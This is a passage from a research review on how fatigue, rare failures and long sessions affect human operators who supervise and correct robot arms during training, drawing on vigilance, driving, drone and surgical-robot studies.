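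People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they can't stop searching early. This counts against a second explanation, that people stop too soon when they rarely find anything. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*. Small shapes drifted across a screen for 24 minutes, and people pressed a key only when they saw a target. A target was present in either 10 or 40 percent of the six-second periods. Rarity reduced detection about as much as it did with still pictures, though the effect was modest in both. Averaged over the two kinds of display, people detected 43.5 percent of the rarer targets and 48.4 percent of the more common ones. Becker and colleagues suggest that when targets are rare, an item has to stand out more before people look at it closely.

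In a second experiment, people searched for two shapes at once. Half the periods contained a target, but one shape was four times as common as the other, and people still detected the rarer shape less often. A robot operator could likewise miss an unusual kind of failure while handling frequent, familiar ones.

In a conference presentation, *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, Paavola and Moore (2025) reported the prevalence effect for events that unfold over time. Participants watched grey discs that faded and brightened, and looked for any disc that stayed faint too long. The task resembles watching for a gripper that has paused too long over a part.

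### A stricter cut-off can be sensible

In the first experiment by Kosovicheva and colleagues, drivers also raised fewer false alarms when hazards were rare (1.4 percent, compared with 8.6 percent when hazards were more frequent). Their sensitivity barely changed, but their response criterion rose from 0.24 to 0.99, meaning they were less willing to report a hazard.

Signal detection theory predicts such a change even in someone who never tires. Suppose an operator wants to make as few errors as possible and considers a missed failure and a needless takeover equally bad. If p is the share of attempts that need help, the best criterion is

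c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

With d′ fixed at 2.5, the formula gives the following results.

| Attempts that need help | Best criterion (c) | Failures missed | Healthy attempts interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.16 | 8% | 14% |
| 5% | 1.18 | 47% | 0.8% |

An alert operator following this rule would miss nearly half of the rare failures. Keeping the early criterion would be worse by the operator's own standard, because at 180 attempts an hour it would catch about three and a half more failures an hour but add some 22 needless takeovers. If a missed failure is ten times as bad as a needless takeover, the best miss rate when 5 percent of attempts fail drops from 47 to 16 percent. Telling operators how much each error matters therefore gives them a definite aim. A general warning may do little, since Kosovicheva and colleagues found no clear benefit from telling drivers about the effect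 and asking them to resist it.

Feedback also changed the effect. When the drivers got no feedback after each clip, they missed rare and common hazards at about the same rate. When they heard only about hazards they had missed, the effect returned but was weaker, and they missed 25.6 percent of rare hazards and 16.1 percent of common ones. This last condition most resembles robot supervision, where missed failures usually become obvious but needless takeovers do not. However, Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback and still found a strong effect, so feedback cannot be essential in every task.

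### Rarity can make the mind wander

*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) makes it harder to separate rarity from fatigue. The analysis covered 60 people who searched for a coloured T among Ls through 1,420 displays. Targets appeared in 10 percent of the displays for one group and 50 percent for the other. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the search or something else.

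On displays that contained a target, people in the low-prevalence group reported more mind-wandering, and people whose minds had wandered missed more targets. Adding prevalence to statistical models that already included mind-wandering improved them little. Dewis and colleagues do not conclude that mind-wandering explains the whole effect, because the best models were only slightly better than the others and years of earlier research suggest that prevalence also has a direct effect. They also controlled prevalence but not mind-wandering, so they cannot rule out that something else caused both the mind-wandering and the misses.

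If they are right, a policy that rarely fails may cause the lapses that laboratory researchers would attribute to tiredness. Rare failures and time on task would then be partly the same problem, and a fresh operator supervising a nearly finished policy might start to lose focus within minutes.

### Is it complacent to look away from a reliable robot?

Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its failures warrant. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the classic experiments on it in 1993. People steered and managed fuel in a simplified flight simulator while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with faults. The system sometimes failed, and people had to detect those failures. Its reliability stayed constant for some people and alternated between high and low for others. After about 20 minutes, people using the system with constant reliability were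 detecting far fewer failures than the others. When watching the gauges was their only task, people detected failures very well whether or not reliability varied.

A learning robot fits neither condition exactly, because its reliability changes, but mostly in one direction. Towards the end of training it may hardly change at all, and that stage is the most like the constant-reliability condition. An operator who watches one robot and does nothing else should be less likely to miss mistakes than the simulator pilots were. An operator who also resets scenes, checks labels or watches a second robot is in a situation more like the pilots'.

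Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how people divide attention between instruments, objected to the word "complacency". A person with three tasks cannot look at everything at once, so it makes sense to look less often at whatever rarely goes wrong. Even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. To call an operator complacent, a researcher must work out how often a good operator would have looked and show that this one looked less.

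The objection is fair, and it applies strongly to robots. If failures drop from 108 an hour to 9, a glance at the robot is only one-twelfth as likely to catch one. Looking less often may be reasonable if the operator has other useful work, though less so if each remaining failure is valuable for training. A count of misses cannot show whether an operator is complacent. Researchers would need to record where operators look and decide beforehand how often they should look. Otherwise, they can only infer complacency. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) lists it among an operator's hidden states, along with trust, boredom and vigilance, and notes that many such states are hard to define precisely or measure directly.

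### Fewer misses, but a larger share

It matters how a laboratory counts missed failures. Suppose, for example, that a robot makes 180 attempts an hour and its operator misses a larger share of failures at the end of the session than at the start.

| | First hour | Last hour |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that fail without help | 60% | 5% |
| Failures | 108 | 9 |
| Share of failures missed | 5% | 30% |
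| Failures left uncorrected | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| Failures corrected | 102.6 | 6.3 |

The operator misses half as many of the robot's mistakes, but the share missed rises sixfold. A manager who looked only at the number of misses would think the operator had improved, and one who looked only at the share would think the session had become dangerous.

The number of uncorrected failures is usually a better guide to safety than the share the operator misses. If every uncorrected failure is equally likely to break a part or strain the arm, the last hour is half as risky as the first. The share matters more when a single failure could cause serious harm and the operator is supposed to prevent it, because the share is then the probability that the operator will not. If the robot could injure someone, a miss rate of 30 percent would be unacceptable even if the robot rarely failed.

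When the policy is learning the last difficult cases, the share of mistakes the operator misses matters more than the number. Losing five corrections out of more than a hundred in the first hour makes little difference. In the last hour the robot makes only nine mistakes, and the operator corrects about six. If the policy needs 50 more corrections, collecting them takes nearly eight hours at 6.3 an hour, but would take less than six at the original miss rate of 5 percent. The loss is worse if the operator tends to miss the same subtle failure each time, because the policy may then get no corrections for it.

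The misses also make training look more successful than it is if a laboratory judges the policy by takeovers alone. In the last hour, 5 percent of attempts need help, but the operator takes over in only 3.5 percent.

### Telling tiredness from rarity

A laboratory could separate the two causes by replaying recorded attempts. It would first record a robot working without help, so that it knew how each attempt ended, and then sort the recordings into sets of equal difficulty. Operators would watch one set at the start of a three-hour session and another at the end, pressing a button whenever they would have taken over. Half the operators would see failures in 50 percent of the recordings in both sets, and the other half would see failures in 5 percent.

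If misses rise between the first and last sets at a fixed failure rate, time on task is the likely cause, because the later failures are no rarer or harder to spot than the earlier ones. If the 5 percent group misses more from the start, the rarity of failures is the cause. If misses rise more steeply in one group than in the other, each cause makes the other worse.

The rare-failure condition needs many operators because each one sees few failures. At 180 attempts an hour, 20 minutes of recordings contain 60 attempts, and a 5 percent failure rate means only three failures. Forty operators would provide 120 failures, enough to estimate a miss rate of 30 percent to within about eight points either way. The estimate would be less precise if miss rates varied a lot between operators. Kosovicheva and colleagues had the same problem in their rarest condition, where each driver saw only five hazards.

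Expectations could carry over as well. An operator who has just watched an hour of successes may begin the last set needing more evidence before reporting a failure, whatever that set's actual failure rate. The laboratory should therefore announce the failure rate and give a few minutes of practice before each set. It should also give everyone the same mix of steering and watching between the two sets.

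Recordings test only how well operators watch, since nobody can correct a robot in a video. To test steering as well, the laboratory could switch off learning and have operators supervise a fixed policy for three hours. If they supervised an early version of the policy, failures would stay common throughout, so rarity could not explain extra misses late in the session. A late version would fail rarely from the first minute, when the operator is still fresh.

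## Do takeovers come later after hours of watching?

If a lapse of attention delays a takeover by a few seconds, a crooked plug may already have jammed, and the operator has to start the correction from a worse position. It is hard to tell whether these delays grow over a long session, because takeovers can also come late for reasons unrelated to fatigue.

### What makes up the delay?

Takeover delay, counted from the moment the robot needs help, has three parts:

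takeover delay = time to notice + time to decide + time to gain control

Suppose a gripper closes on a plug at a bad angle while the operator is looking at a phone. The operator notices after 2 seconds, watches for another 1.5 seconds in case the policy lets go and tries again, then takes half a second to grip the SpaceMouse and push, for a total delay of 4 seconds. Lapses of attention make noticing slower. Reluctance makes deciding slower, but so does a justified belief that the policy will recover. Gaining control takes longer when the operator's hands are sore or resting in their lap. A log that records only the moment of takeover doesn't show how long each step took.

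When an alarm prompts the takeover, the person doesn't have to notice the failure, only work out what it is. Researchers can then time the response from the alarm, but this omits the delay before the alarm sounded. If the alarm sounds five seconds after the failure and the person responds one second later, the takeover comes six seconds after the failure. The supervisor of a human-gated robot usually has no alarm and must notice the failure first. Experiments with alarms therefore leave out most of the work of noticing, which seems to be what long watching is most likely to affect.

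Without an alarm, the operator never notices some failures, so the average takeover delay can be misleading. Suppose that each attempt times out after nine seconds, as in the set-up of Stranghöner and colleagues. In the first hour, an operator catches all of 20 failures, each after two seconds. In the third hour, the operator catches 14 of 20, again after two seconds each, and doesn't notice the other six before the attempts time out. The average takeover delay is still two seconds, but the share of failures still uncorrected after three seconds has risen from zero to 30 percent.

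### Four hours with four simulated vehicles

A laboratory at MIT ran some of the longest experiments on this kind of supervision. In *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, Hart (2010) had 30 people each supervise a simulated boat and three simulated aircraft for four hours. The vehicles searched a map for targets and followed them, and one armed aircraft destroyed any that were hostile. Software planned the routes. The operator chose areas to search, identified targets, approved strikes, and reviewed a new plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the group.

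Hart made the work slow on purpose. A vehicle took almost an hour to cross the map, and there were only four targets, with a new one becoming possible to find at the start of each hour. Participants sat three to a room, each with a separate mission. They could eat, talk, read, or use their phones and the internet.

Hart used video recordings to classify each person's attention over time. On average, people were focused (only watching or using the display) for 34 percent of the time, divided (watching it while doing something else) for 22 percent and distracted (not looking at it) for 44 percent. The focused share fell in the second hour and again in the third. It was slightly higher in the fourth, but that difference was not statistically significant. The on-screen timeline greyed out half an hour before the end, so some people may have paid more attention because they knew they had nearly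 finished.

The decline that Hart calls a loss of vigilance is a decline in how much people watched, which is different from how quickly they noticed a target. More focused people tended to find and destroy targets sooner, but the correlation was modest (0.37) and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Hart also found no general drop in performance compared with an earlier experiment in which people were much busier, though the comparison is rough because the earlier sessions lasted only ten minutes and the vehicles in them moved ten times as fast. In the slow version, more than a third of the 30 people destroyed every hostile target, and five destroyed none.

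People also made work for themselves. The mission required just under 2 percent of their time, or about four and a half minutes in four hours. They were busy for 11.4 percent, or about 27 minutes, mostly because they revised plans and added search areas that nobody had asked for. The three groups were about equally busy, even though the software prompted some three times as often as others.

Busier people found and destroyed targets sooner, but their vehicles were worse at tracking targets already found. In Hart's statistical model, each extra percentage point of busy time went with a loss of about 0.6 points in tracking. Hart attributes this loss to interruptions that kept the software from following its own plan.

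A bored robot supervisor might likewise take over when the policy would have managed alone. Long watching might therefore make some takeovers come too early, although people usually worry about late ones. Zhao and colleagues found that unneeded takeovers can make the policy dependent on help.

### Good supervisors can look away, if the task is slow

Hart looked more closely at the eight people with the best scores for finding and destroying targets.

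| Rank | Focused | Divided | Distracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 13% | 12% |
| 2 | 45% | 18% | 37% |
| 3 | 51% | 26% | 23% |
| 4 | 31% | 26% | 43% |
| 5 | 56% | 9% | 35% |
| 6 | 21% | 9% | 70% |
| 7 | 17% | 15% | 69% |
| 8 | 41% | 23% | 36% |

The winner hardly spoke and rarely looked away. The runner-up spent about two hours arguing about politics with a neighbour, but turned back to his screen about 42 times an hour. As a group, the top eight were distracted 41 percent of the time, almost as much as everyone else, at 44 percent. Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues (2013) evidently describe the same experiment in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, and conclude that people can manage distraction by switching attention efficiently.

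Someone who checks the screen 42 times an hour looks about every 86 seconds. If the checks are evenly spaced, the average delay between a problem starting at a random moment and the next check is 43 seconds. That delay may hardly matter for a vehicle that needs an hour to cross the map, but a robot arm that makes an attempt every fifteen seconds would get through nearly six attempts between checks.

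The length of each look away also matters more than the total. Suppose two operators each look away for one-sixth of the session. If one takes half-second glances, a failure that starts during a glance goes unseen for a quarter of a second on average. If the other looks away for 12 seconds at a time, such a failure goes unseen for six seconds on average, which is two-thirds of a nine-second attempt. Hart's percentages would be the same for both operators.

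It is also uncertain whether switching helped the runner-up. Hart identified the strategy by looking back at what this successful participant did, so it may not be why he did well. Sources also disagree on how much of the time he was distracted. Hart reports 37 percent, and Mastracchio and colleagues report almost a third. Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, report 45 percent, apparently because they swapped his focused and distracted shares.

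Mkrtchyan and colleagues tried to encourage the strategy in others. Nine people supervised similar simulated vehicles in two four-hour sessions. In one session, chimes reminded them to check the display. The chimes made no significant difference to performance, though a moderate effect could easily go undetected with nine people.

More surprisingly, these people were focused for 64 percent of the time and distracted for only 12 percent, even though their sessions were as long as Hart's and offered plenty of distractions. Most had scored low on a questionnaire about how easily they got bored. Session length alone is evidently a poor predictor of how closely a particular person will watch.

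People were also less focused in their second session than in their first, but their scores did not differ significantly. Several said they knew the display better by then and didn't need to watch it so much. Familiarity with the display could also explain some of the decline Hart recorded over four hours.

### Do responses get slower?

Both MIT experiments provide more evidence about where people looked than about how fast they reacted. Mastracchio and colleagues report in their abstract that reaction times to system-generated events "generally decreased" over the four hours. Taken literally, this means that people reacted faster while watching less, perhaps because of practice. But they write in the same sentence that people's ability to stay focused also decreased, so they may have meant that performance got worse. Either way, the system prompted many of these responses, and someone who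 responds quickly to a prompt may not notice a problem without one.

Hart found that people with more mandatory work took longer to answer chat messages and carry out search requests, and suggests that boredom had reduced their mental capacity. However, the measure of mandatory work included the time people spent on each task, so slow people would have had higher totals. The correlation therefore cannot establish whether more work made people slower.

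A decline can also start later than in Mackworth's clock test. In a two-hour simulation, 131 students supervised four drones with software that recommended answers to two surveillance tasks. When the software was unreliable, accuracy on the harder task was fairly stable for the first 45 minutes, fell over the next hour, and recovered in the last 15 minutes. The students also agreed with the software less often on that task over time, although one might expect tired people to rely on it more. They left more items unanswered in the second hour than early on. Items expired after 20 or 30 seconds, so the students may have missed some of them by responding too slowly. But they also had several other tasks, and may have skipped some items deliberately.

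Thornburg, Peterse and Liu used a better design for measuring the effect of elapsed time on responses. They had 36 people work in a simulated nuclear control room for four hours and respond to an alarm, and they varied when it sounded. This design lets researchers compare responses after one hour with responses after three without sounding alarms often enough to keep people awake.

A robot laboratory could borrow the design and replace the alarm with an unannounced failure. Operators would supervise a policy that was no longer learning and rarely failed. The robot would make the same planned bad grasp after 30 minutes for some operators and after 150 minutes for others. The laboratory would know exactly when the failure began, so it could compare how long each group took to notice it. Each operator would provide only one delay, so the experiment would need many operators.

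### Drivers can slow down within minutes

Driving experiments are closer to robot arm supervision than the drone experiments are, because drivers often have only seconds to respond. But the driving sessions are much shorter. McWilliams and Ward list 20 papers on drivers who supervised partly automated cars, and the longest drive lasted an hour. Drivers were on real roads in only two of the papers, and in 14 of the others they faced staged emergencies in a simulator.

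The clearest comparisons are between automated and manual driving. In one simulator experiment with 168 people, a parked van suddenly pulled out in front of the car after a drive of 10 or 30 minutes. People supervising the automation responded more slowly than people driving manually. In another experiment, drivers responded faster when the automation handled only one part of the driving, such as speed, than when it handled both speed and steering.

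These differences could come from the position of people's hands and feet rather than from poor attention. Someone already driving may have a foot near the brake and both hands on the wheel, while a supervisor may first have to move them there. The supervisor would then respond later even if both saw the van at the same moment. Comparing responses early and late in a session under the same automation is a better way to measure the effect of time on task. The table gives the review's results on this, together with two comparisons with manual driving.

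| Measure | Setting | Drive | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to a vibration on the skin | Real road | 60 min | 22 | Slower than in manual driving, and slower still in the second half |
| Looking at the road ahead | Real road | About 13 min | 10 | Less than in manual driving |
| One emergency per drive | Simulator | 2, 5 or 10 min | 24 | Slower after longer drives |
| Fifteen emergencies | Simulator | 40 min | 22 | Slower as the drive went on |
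| Ten emergencies | Simulator | 10 min | 25 | Slower as the drive went on |
| Spotting a certain billboard | Simulator | 10 min | 25 | Slower, but not significantly |
| Spotting red cars | Simulator | 40 min | 22 | No significant change |
| Two emergencies, automated or manual | Simulator | 20 min | 30 | No significant difference |

In three simulator experiments, participants responded more slowly to emergencies as drives went on, and in two of those the drives lasted no more than ten minutes. Robot supervisors plausibly slow down early in a quiet spell too, but these results don't show what happens in the third hour. Responses may keep slowing, or they may level off, as attention did in Hart's experiment.

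The real-road result is useful because the drivers were in actual traffic and the slowing continued during the automated drive. However, researchers cannot safely stage emergencies on a public highway, so the drivers pressed a button when they felt a vibration. This measures how fast people react to a prompt, without requiring them to judge whether the car is in trouble. Drivers showed no reliable slowing in the tests that asked them to spot a billboard or a red car for themselves. Those tests were still unlike robot supervision, because a red car is easy to recognise and nothing bad happens if the driver reports it late.

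McWilliams and Ward group several kinds of emergency together. In some, the car asks the driver to take over. In others, the automation switches itself off or fails to detect an obstacle, and the driver may have to notice this unaided. Slower responses across the whole group could come from slower noticing, deciding or moving. The null result with 30 drivers is also hard to interpret, because an experiment that small, with only two emergencies per drive, could miss a real difference.

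The tests can also keep drivers alert. McWilliams and Ward warn that frequent emergencies may prevent the underload that researchers want to study, and that a detection task may give drivers more to do. Researchers also usually stop a simulated drive after a crash. If the drivers whose reactions slowed most crashed first, the later measurements would come mainly from better drivers, and the average slowing would look smaller than it was.

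The review tried to leave out research on sleepiness, so it cannot be used to estimate how much poor sleep delays a takeover. In practice, sleepiness is hard to separate from boredom. Chong and Baldwin cite several studies that link driving automation with drowsiness, which suggests that a long, quiet drive can cause both. A robot laboratory that tests operators late in the day would also struggle to separate them, because the longest sessions would tend to end latest.

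### A late takeover can be a good one

All of these comparisons treat a slower response as worse. That is reasonable when there is an obstacle in the road, but a robot in difficulty may recover on its own. Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and Monash University studied when people chose to help such a robot (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026, *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*).

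Twenty-seven people watched a simulated tracked robot explore four sets of tunnels. Eleven were novices, eleven had some experience of AI or robotics, and five were experienced with the simulator or robotics. In each mission they could help once, by giving the robot a point to drive to. The robot's movements were prerecorded, so everyone saw the same behaviour until they stepped in. In three missions the robot eventually got stuck, and in the fourth it turned back into a tunnel it had already explored.

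Jiang and colleagues timed each takeover relative to the point when the robot had reached the planned failure and been stuck for ten seconds. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the two more experienced groups, who waited until nearer that point. Novices often stepped in early because the robot had stopped or was close to a wall. One intermediate participant reported waiting 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes solved the problem in that time. An experienced participant who stepped in thought afterwards that the robot would probably have corrected itself.

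Waiting before stepping in seemed to help. The robot explored more of the tunnels after help from intermediate or experienced people than after help from novices, whose help made no significant difference compared with leaving the robot alone. However, experienced people also chose better points for the robot to drive to, so their timing doesn't fully explain the better results. In the mission where the robot took the wrong tunnel, it did better without human help. Only a few people noticed the wrong turn and corrected it, because the robot was still moving normally and there was no stall to alert them.

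The evidence that experience delays takeovers is weaker than it looks from the published p-values. The analysis appears to treat each person's four takeovers as coming from four different people, so it has 96 error degrees of freedom instead of the 24 appropriate for comparing 27 people in three groups. There were only five experienced participants, so one unusually patient person could shift that group's result. The choice of tunnels affected timing more than expertise did.

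The experiment by Jiang and colleagues suggests that longer delays late in a session could come from what the operator has learned about the policy. It is not evidence about fatigue, because they did not test time on task.

### From vehicles to robot arms

The drone experiments are closest to robot supervision in session length, and the driving experiments are closest in how quickly events unfold. Neither set includes the frequent hands-on corrections of a training session. An extra second of delay makes almost no difference to a vehicle that takes an hour to cross a map, but a car at 60 miles an hour travels 27 metres in that time. A robot arm moving at ten centimetres a second travels ten centimetres, which is enough to push a plug hard against the wrong part of a socket.

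Even the reference point that Jiang and colleagues used, ten seconds of being stuck, would not work for some robot arms, because a whole attempt at the connector task takes only nine seconds. A laboratory would need a different starting point for each kind of failure, such as the moment when the gripper closes at a bad angle or when the plug first touches the edge of the slot. If one laboratory starts timing at the grasp and another at the contact, the same takeover may count as four seconds late in the first and half a second late in the second.

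Early in training, frequent takeovers probably protect operators against some of the slowing that drivers experience, because an operator who has just been steering still has a hand on the SpaceMouse and is probably still watching the arm. Later, when the policy rarely fails, ten minutes may pass without a takeover. The operator is then much more like a driver in an automated car, and may have let go of the SpaceMouse. In that case, the time since the last takeover could predict the delay in the next takeover better than the time since the session began.

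The hardware can also affect how quickly the operator gains control. A leader arm that moves with the robot, like that of Zhao and colleagues, could shorten this time after a long quiet spell, but it would not help an operator who was looking elsewhere.

Some takeovers therefore probably come later during long quiet periods, but we don't know how much later in a robot laboratory. The change may first appear in the slowest takeovers. An operator who has occasional brief lapses of attention will still respond quickly to most failures, so the typical delay could stay the same while the longest delays grow. This is an inference from how lapses work, and a laboratory could check it by comparing the slowest tenth of takeovers in each hour as well as the average.

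The laboratory could also sort failures by whether the policy can recover from them, to help tell whether operators take over later because they know the policy better or because their attention is failing. The policy may recover from a clumsy grasp but not from dropping a part off the table, so an operator who has learned its habits has good reason to wait longer only after the clumsy grasp. If delays grow only for recoverable failures, the operator has probably become more patient. If they grow just as much for unrecoverable ones, the operator has probably become slower to notice or to act.

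## How does tiredness affect corrections and the data the robot learns from?

An operator who takes over at the right moment still has to steer the robot out of trouble, and the robot learns from both good and bad steering. Tiredness could make the steering worse. But many corrections are poor even when the operator has no reason to be tired, so a clumsy correction late in the day is, by itself, only weak evidence of tiredness.

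### How good are corrections to begin with?

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people with experience of steering robots as they supervised a simulated robot arm learning three tasks. They watched two camera views and used a SpaceMouse to take over when the robot was failing or making too little progress. The robot learned with HIL-SERL, and the 24 training runs produced about 200,000 time steps, of which some 40,000 were corrections.

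People tended to take over after the robot stalled. Its progress had slowed or reversed over the steps before a takeover, although its next action was about as good as at other times. In recordings set aside for testing, a rule based on progress over the last nine steps flagged 61 percent of the steps at which people intervened. However, people had left the robot alone at more than four in five of the steps the rule flagged, so stalls only partly explain when people intervened.

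To score the corrections, the researchers trained a reference policy for each task and used it to estimate how many steps the robot still needed to reach the goal. The robot earns a reward of 1 for finishing and nothing before that. Each step of waiting multiplies the value of that reward by a discount, γ, slightly below one. A position n steps from the goal is therefore worth γⁿ, and the researchers can work back from the value to n. If γ is 0.99, for example, a value of 0.74 means about 30 steps to go. They then calculated

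suboptimality = steps to the goal after the person's action / steps to the goal after the best action

A perfect action scores 1. Corrections averaged 3.16, and full demonstrations of the task by people averaged 1.91.

The score is an average of ratios, so the same delay raises it more when the robot is near the goal. An action that turns 2 remaining steps into 8 scores 4, while one that turns 50 into 56 scores only 1.12, although both add six steps. An average above 3 therefore does not mean that corrections took three times as long as necessary. Since an ordinary wrong move adds only a step or two, the average suggests that many poor actions happened near the goal or had lasting effects, such as a dropped part. Errors in the estimated values could also inflate the average.

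A second score covers a whole correction and is easier to interpret:

progress = (steps to go at the start − steps to go at the end) / steps in the correction

If a correction lasts 20 steps and brings the robot from 60 steps away from the goal to 45, it scores 0.75. If it leaves the robot 64 steps away, it scores −0.2. In the experiment, 83.0 percent of corrections scored below 1, which is unsurprising because, with exact estimates, only perfect steering would score 1 and nothing could score higher. More worryingly, 30.1 percent scored below zero, meaning they left the robot further from the goal than before. Necessary retreats should not explain these negative scores, because the quickest way to free a jammed part starts with backing it out, and a good reference policy would count that as progress.

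The corrections still helped on balance. Depending on the participant, the person's action was better than the robot's in 52 to 70 percent of cases, though the lower end is close to half. Some actions that seemed bad may have been sensible alternatives. For example, if the reference policy has learned to grasp an object from the left, it may rate a good grasp from the right too low.

Corrections may be worse than demonstrations because the operator has to start in the middle of a movement they did not choose. *ROVE* (2026), a study led by the robot maker XPENG, describes this problem in humanoid robots. Operators wore a VR headset and matched their posture to the robot's before taking over. Even highly skilled operators often began by hesitating, pulling a hand back, or taking time to get used to the robot's position. *ROVE* contrasts this with robot arms, which people can often correct smoothly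 with a SpaceMouse, but results from Teegavarapu and colleagues suggest that SpaceMouse corrections are not reliably smooth either.

Neither study tests tiredness. Teegavarapu and colleagues compare participants and tasks, but not corrections made early and late in a session. Their runs may also have been too short for tiredness to have much effect. Each participant's three runs came to about 25,000 steps, or 42 minutes at ten steps a second, excluding resets. Anyone with the recordings could still plot each correction's progress score against how long the person had been working. But the policy improves over the same period, so a fair comparison would need early and late corrections that start from similar positions.

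### What happens to steering over several hours?

Surgeons who operate through a robot provide some of the closest evidence. They sit at a console, watch a camera image and move instruments with hand controls, much as a robot operator does during a correction. *Cognitive ergonomics and robotic surgery* (Wong and Crowe, 2024) describes an experiment in which 15 surgeons spent four hours on a robotic-surgery simulator, with a five-minute break after each hour. They repeated three test exercises at the start and end of every hour. Their scores improved slightly in the first hour, but by two hours were significantly worse than at the start and kept falling until the end.

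This is the best evidence here that hours of remote steering make people worse at it, even with short breaks. However, all 15 surgeons worked the full four hours, so the experiment cannot show how much of the decline came from tiredness and how much from boredom with repeating the same exercises. The surgeons also steered almost continuously. An operator whose robot rarely fails may steer for only a few minutes an hour, so their hands should tire more slowly, although they may have more passive fatigue. The surgeons' session is closer to training a robot to fold towels, where Lin and colleagues' operators had to intervene often.

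Much other research on tired surgeons compares them before and after a night shift, which mostly tests the effect of lack of sleep. *Impact of fatigue in surgeons on performance and patient outcome*, a systematic review, covers 24 simulator studies. Eleven found that fatigue made performance worse, 12 found no discernible effect, and one found that tired surgeons did better on the mental part of the task, possibly because they tried harder. The studies covered 460 procedures, or about 19 each, so many were probably too small to detect a moderate effect, and the 12 null results are weak evidence that fatigue is harmless.

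Fatigue may also impair judgement more than hand control. Only six of the 24 studies measured both. Four of those found that both got worse, and in three of the four, mental errors were more pronounced. Wong and Crowe also cite a meta-analysis in which fatigue impaired thinking more than movement. A tired robot operator might therefore steer smoothly but still make a bad correction, such as choosing a grasp that will not fit the slot or handing control back before the part is secure. A laboratory that checked only for shaky movements would miss these errors.

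Muscle fatigue depends heavily on the controls. In *Comparative Study of Ergonomics in Conventional and Robotic-Assisted Laparoscopic Surgery*, expert surgeons stitching on a simulator averaged 2.1 percent muscle fatigue with robotic controls and 11.4 percent with conventional keyhole instruments, though the second figure varied widely between surgeons. A SpaceMouse may be similarly easy on the arms, because it sits on a desk and needs only small movements. A leader arm or a pair of VR controllers probably tires the arms more, because the operator has to hold a hand in the air.

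The Maniformer team at AgiBot, a robot maker, tested displays with people who steer robots to collect training data (*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, 2026). The team timed how long operators worked before they reported discomfort, in nine sessions with each display. It left four unusually short sessions out of its averages, but the last column of the table includes them.

| Display | Sessions the team counted | Average before discomfort | Average of all nine sessions |
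|---|---|---|---|
| 2D screen | 9 | 62 min | 62 min |
| 3D screen | 7 | 63 min | 54 min |
| VR headset | 7 | 19 min | 16 min |

The excluded sessions lasted 17 and 25 minutes with the 3D screen, and 3 and 8 minutes with the headset. If a few people cannot tolerate a display for long, their short sessions are relevant results, and the team should have kept them. Including them doesn't change the finding that screens were clearly more comfortable than the headset.

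The 62-minute figure doesn't show when corrections get worse, because operators can steer well despite a sore neck or badly without any discomfort. Headsets can also cause motion sickness, which is largely separate from the usual effects of time on task. The team counts sessions rather than operators, so its figures don't show how much operators differ.

Wan and Zhou (2023), in *Predicting Human-Robot Team Performance Based on Cognitive Fatigue*, built a theoretical model to predict how fatigue affects the performance of people who steer robots remotely. It combines a formula for how long a movement takes, given its difficulty and the operator's skill, with a model of alertness that depends on sleep, time of day and the demands of the task. As alertness falls, the operator does less work per second. Wan and Zhou ran the model on a hypothetical mission, so its predictions still need testing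 on tired people. The model also assumes that a tired operator gets slower, so it can't represent one who works at the usual speed but takes a longer route or drops the part.

### Practice can hide tiredness

The surgeons' scores rose before they fell, probably because they were still getting used to the exercises. People who supervise robots also improve with practice. The AgiBot team followed six operators who collected data using 2D screens. The operators began at about 180 to 400 successful items an hour and reached 790 to 1,030 after five to seven weeks, roughly 2 to 4.5 times their starting rates. Beginners tended to move one part of the robot at a time, while experienced operators more often moved several parts at once.

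Spread evenly over five working days a week, those gains come to between 2 and 6 percent a day. Learning is usually faster at the start, so a new operator may gain more than that in one sitting. If fatigue roughly offsets that gain by the afternoon, the operator's output will look steady all day.

New operators can also improve within a short session. In a small trial at Siemens, Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation*, asked three beginners to steer a humanoid robot through an object handover. One operator received written advice from an AI system after every attempt, and became faster and made fewer errors over 30 attempts of about 51 seconds each, or about 25 minutes of steering. The other two received no advice on this task and improved less consistently. The trial was too small to separate the effect of the advice from differences in personal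 ability.

A flat curve can therefore mean that nothing changed, or that practice and fatigue cancelled out. For example, an operator might need eight seconds for a typical correction at both the start and the end of a three-hour session. If the same operator needs only seven seconds the next morning, after a night's rest, then by the end of the session practice had probably made corrections a second faster and tiredness had made them a second slower. A laboratory that looked only at the session itself might miss this and conclude that three hours is harmless. The comparison has to use the same failures each time, and it is imperfect because people can also gain or lose some skill overnight.

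*Dataset and Analysis of Long-Term Skill Acquisition in Robot-Assisted Minimally Invasive Surgery* (2025) describes a study in which surgical residents practised three tasks on a surgical robot before, during and after a 26-hour hospital shift, once a month for six months. Improvement from month to month mostly reflects practice, while a drop during the shift that recurs every month points to fatigue. A robot laboratory could repeat the same tasks over its normal working day. The residents were short of sleep as well as tired from work, so the size of any drop in their performance would not apply to an operator who had slept normally.

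Interventions are harder to interpret than test exercises because the robot changes as well as the operator. In *I3L* (2026), three operators with different levels of experience trained a robot arm to hang up a mug, in three rounds of 25 attempts each. The intervention rate fell for all three operators. It ended between 12 and 20 percent even though about half of all attempts still included a takeover, so it must be a share of time, not of attempts. The policy had presumably improved, but the operators may also have become quicker at correcting it, or less willing to step in.

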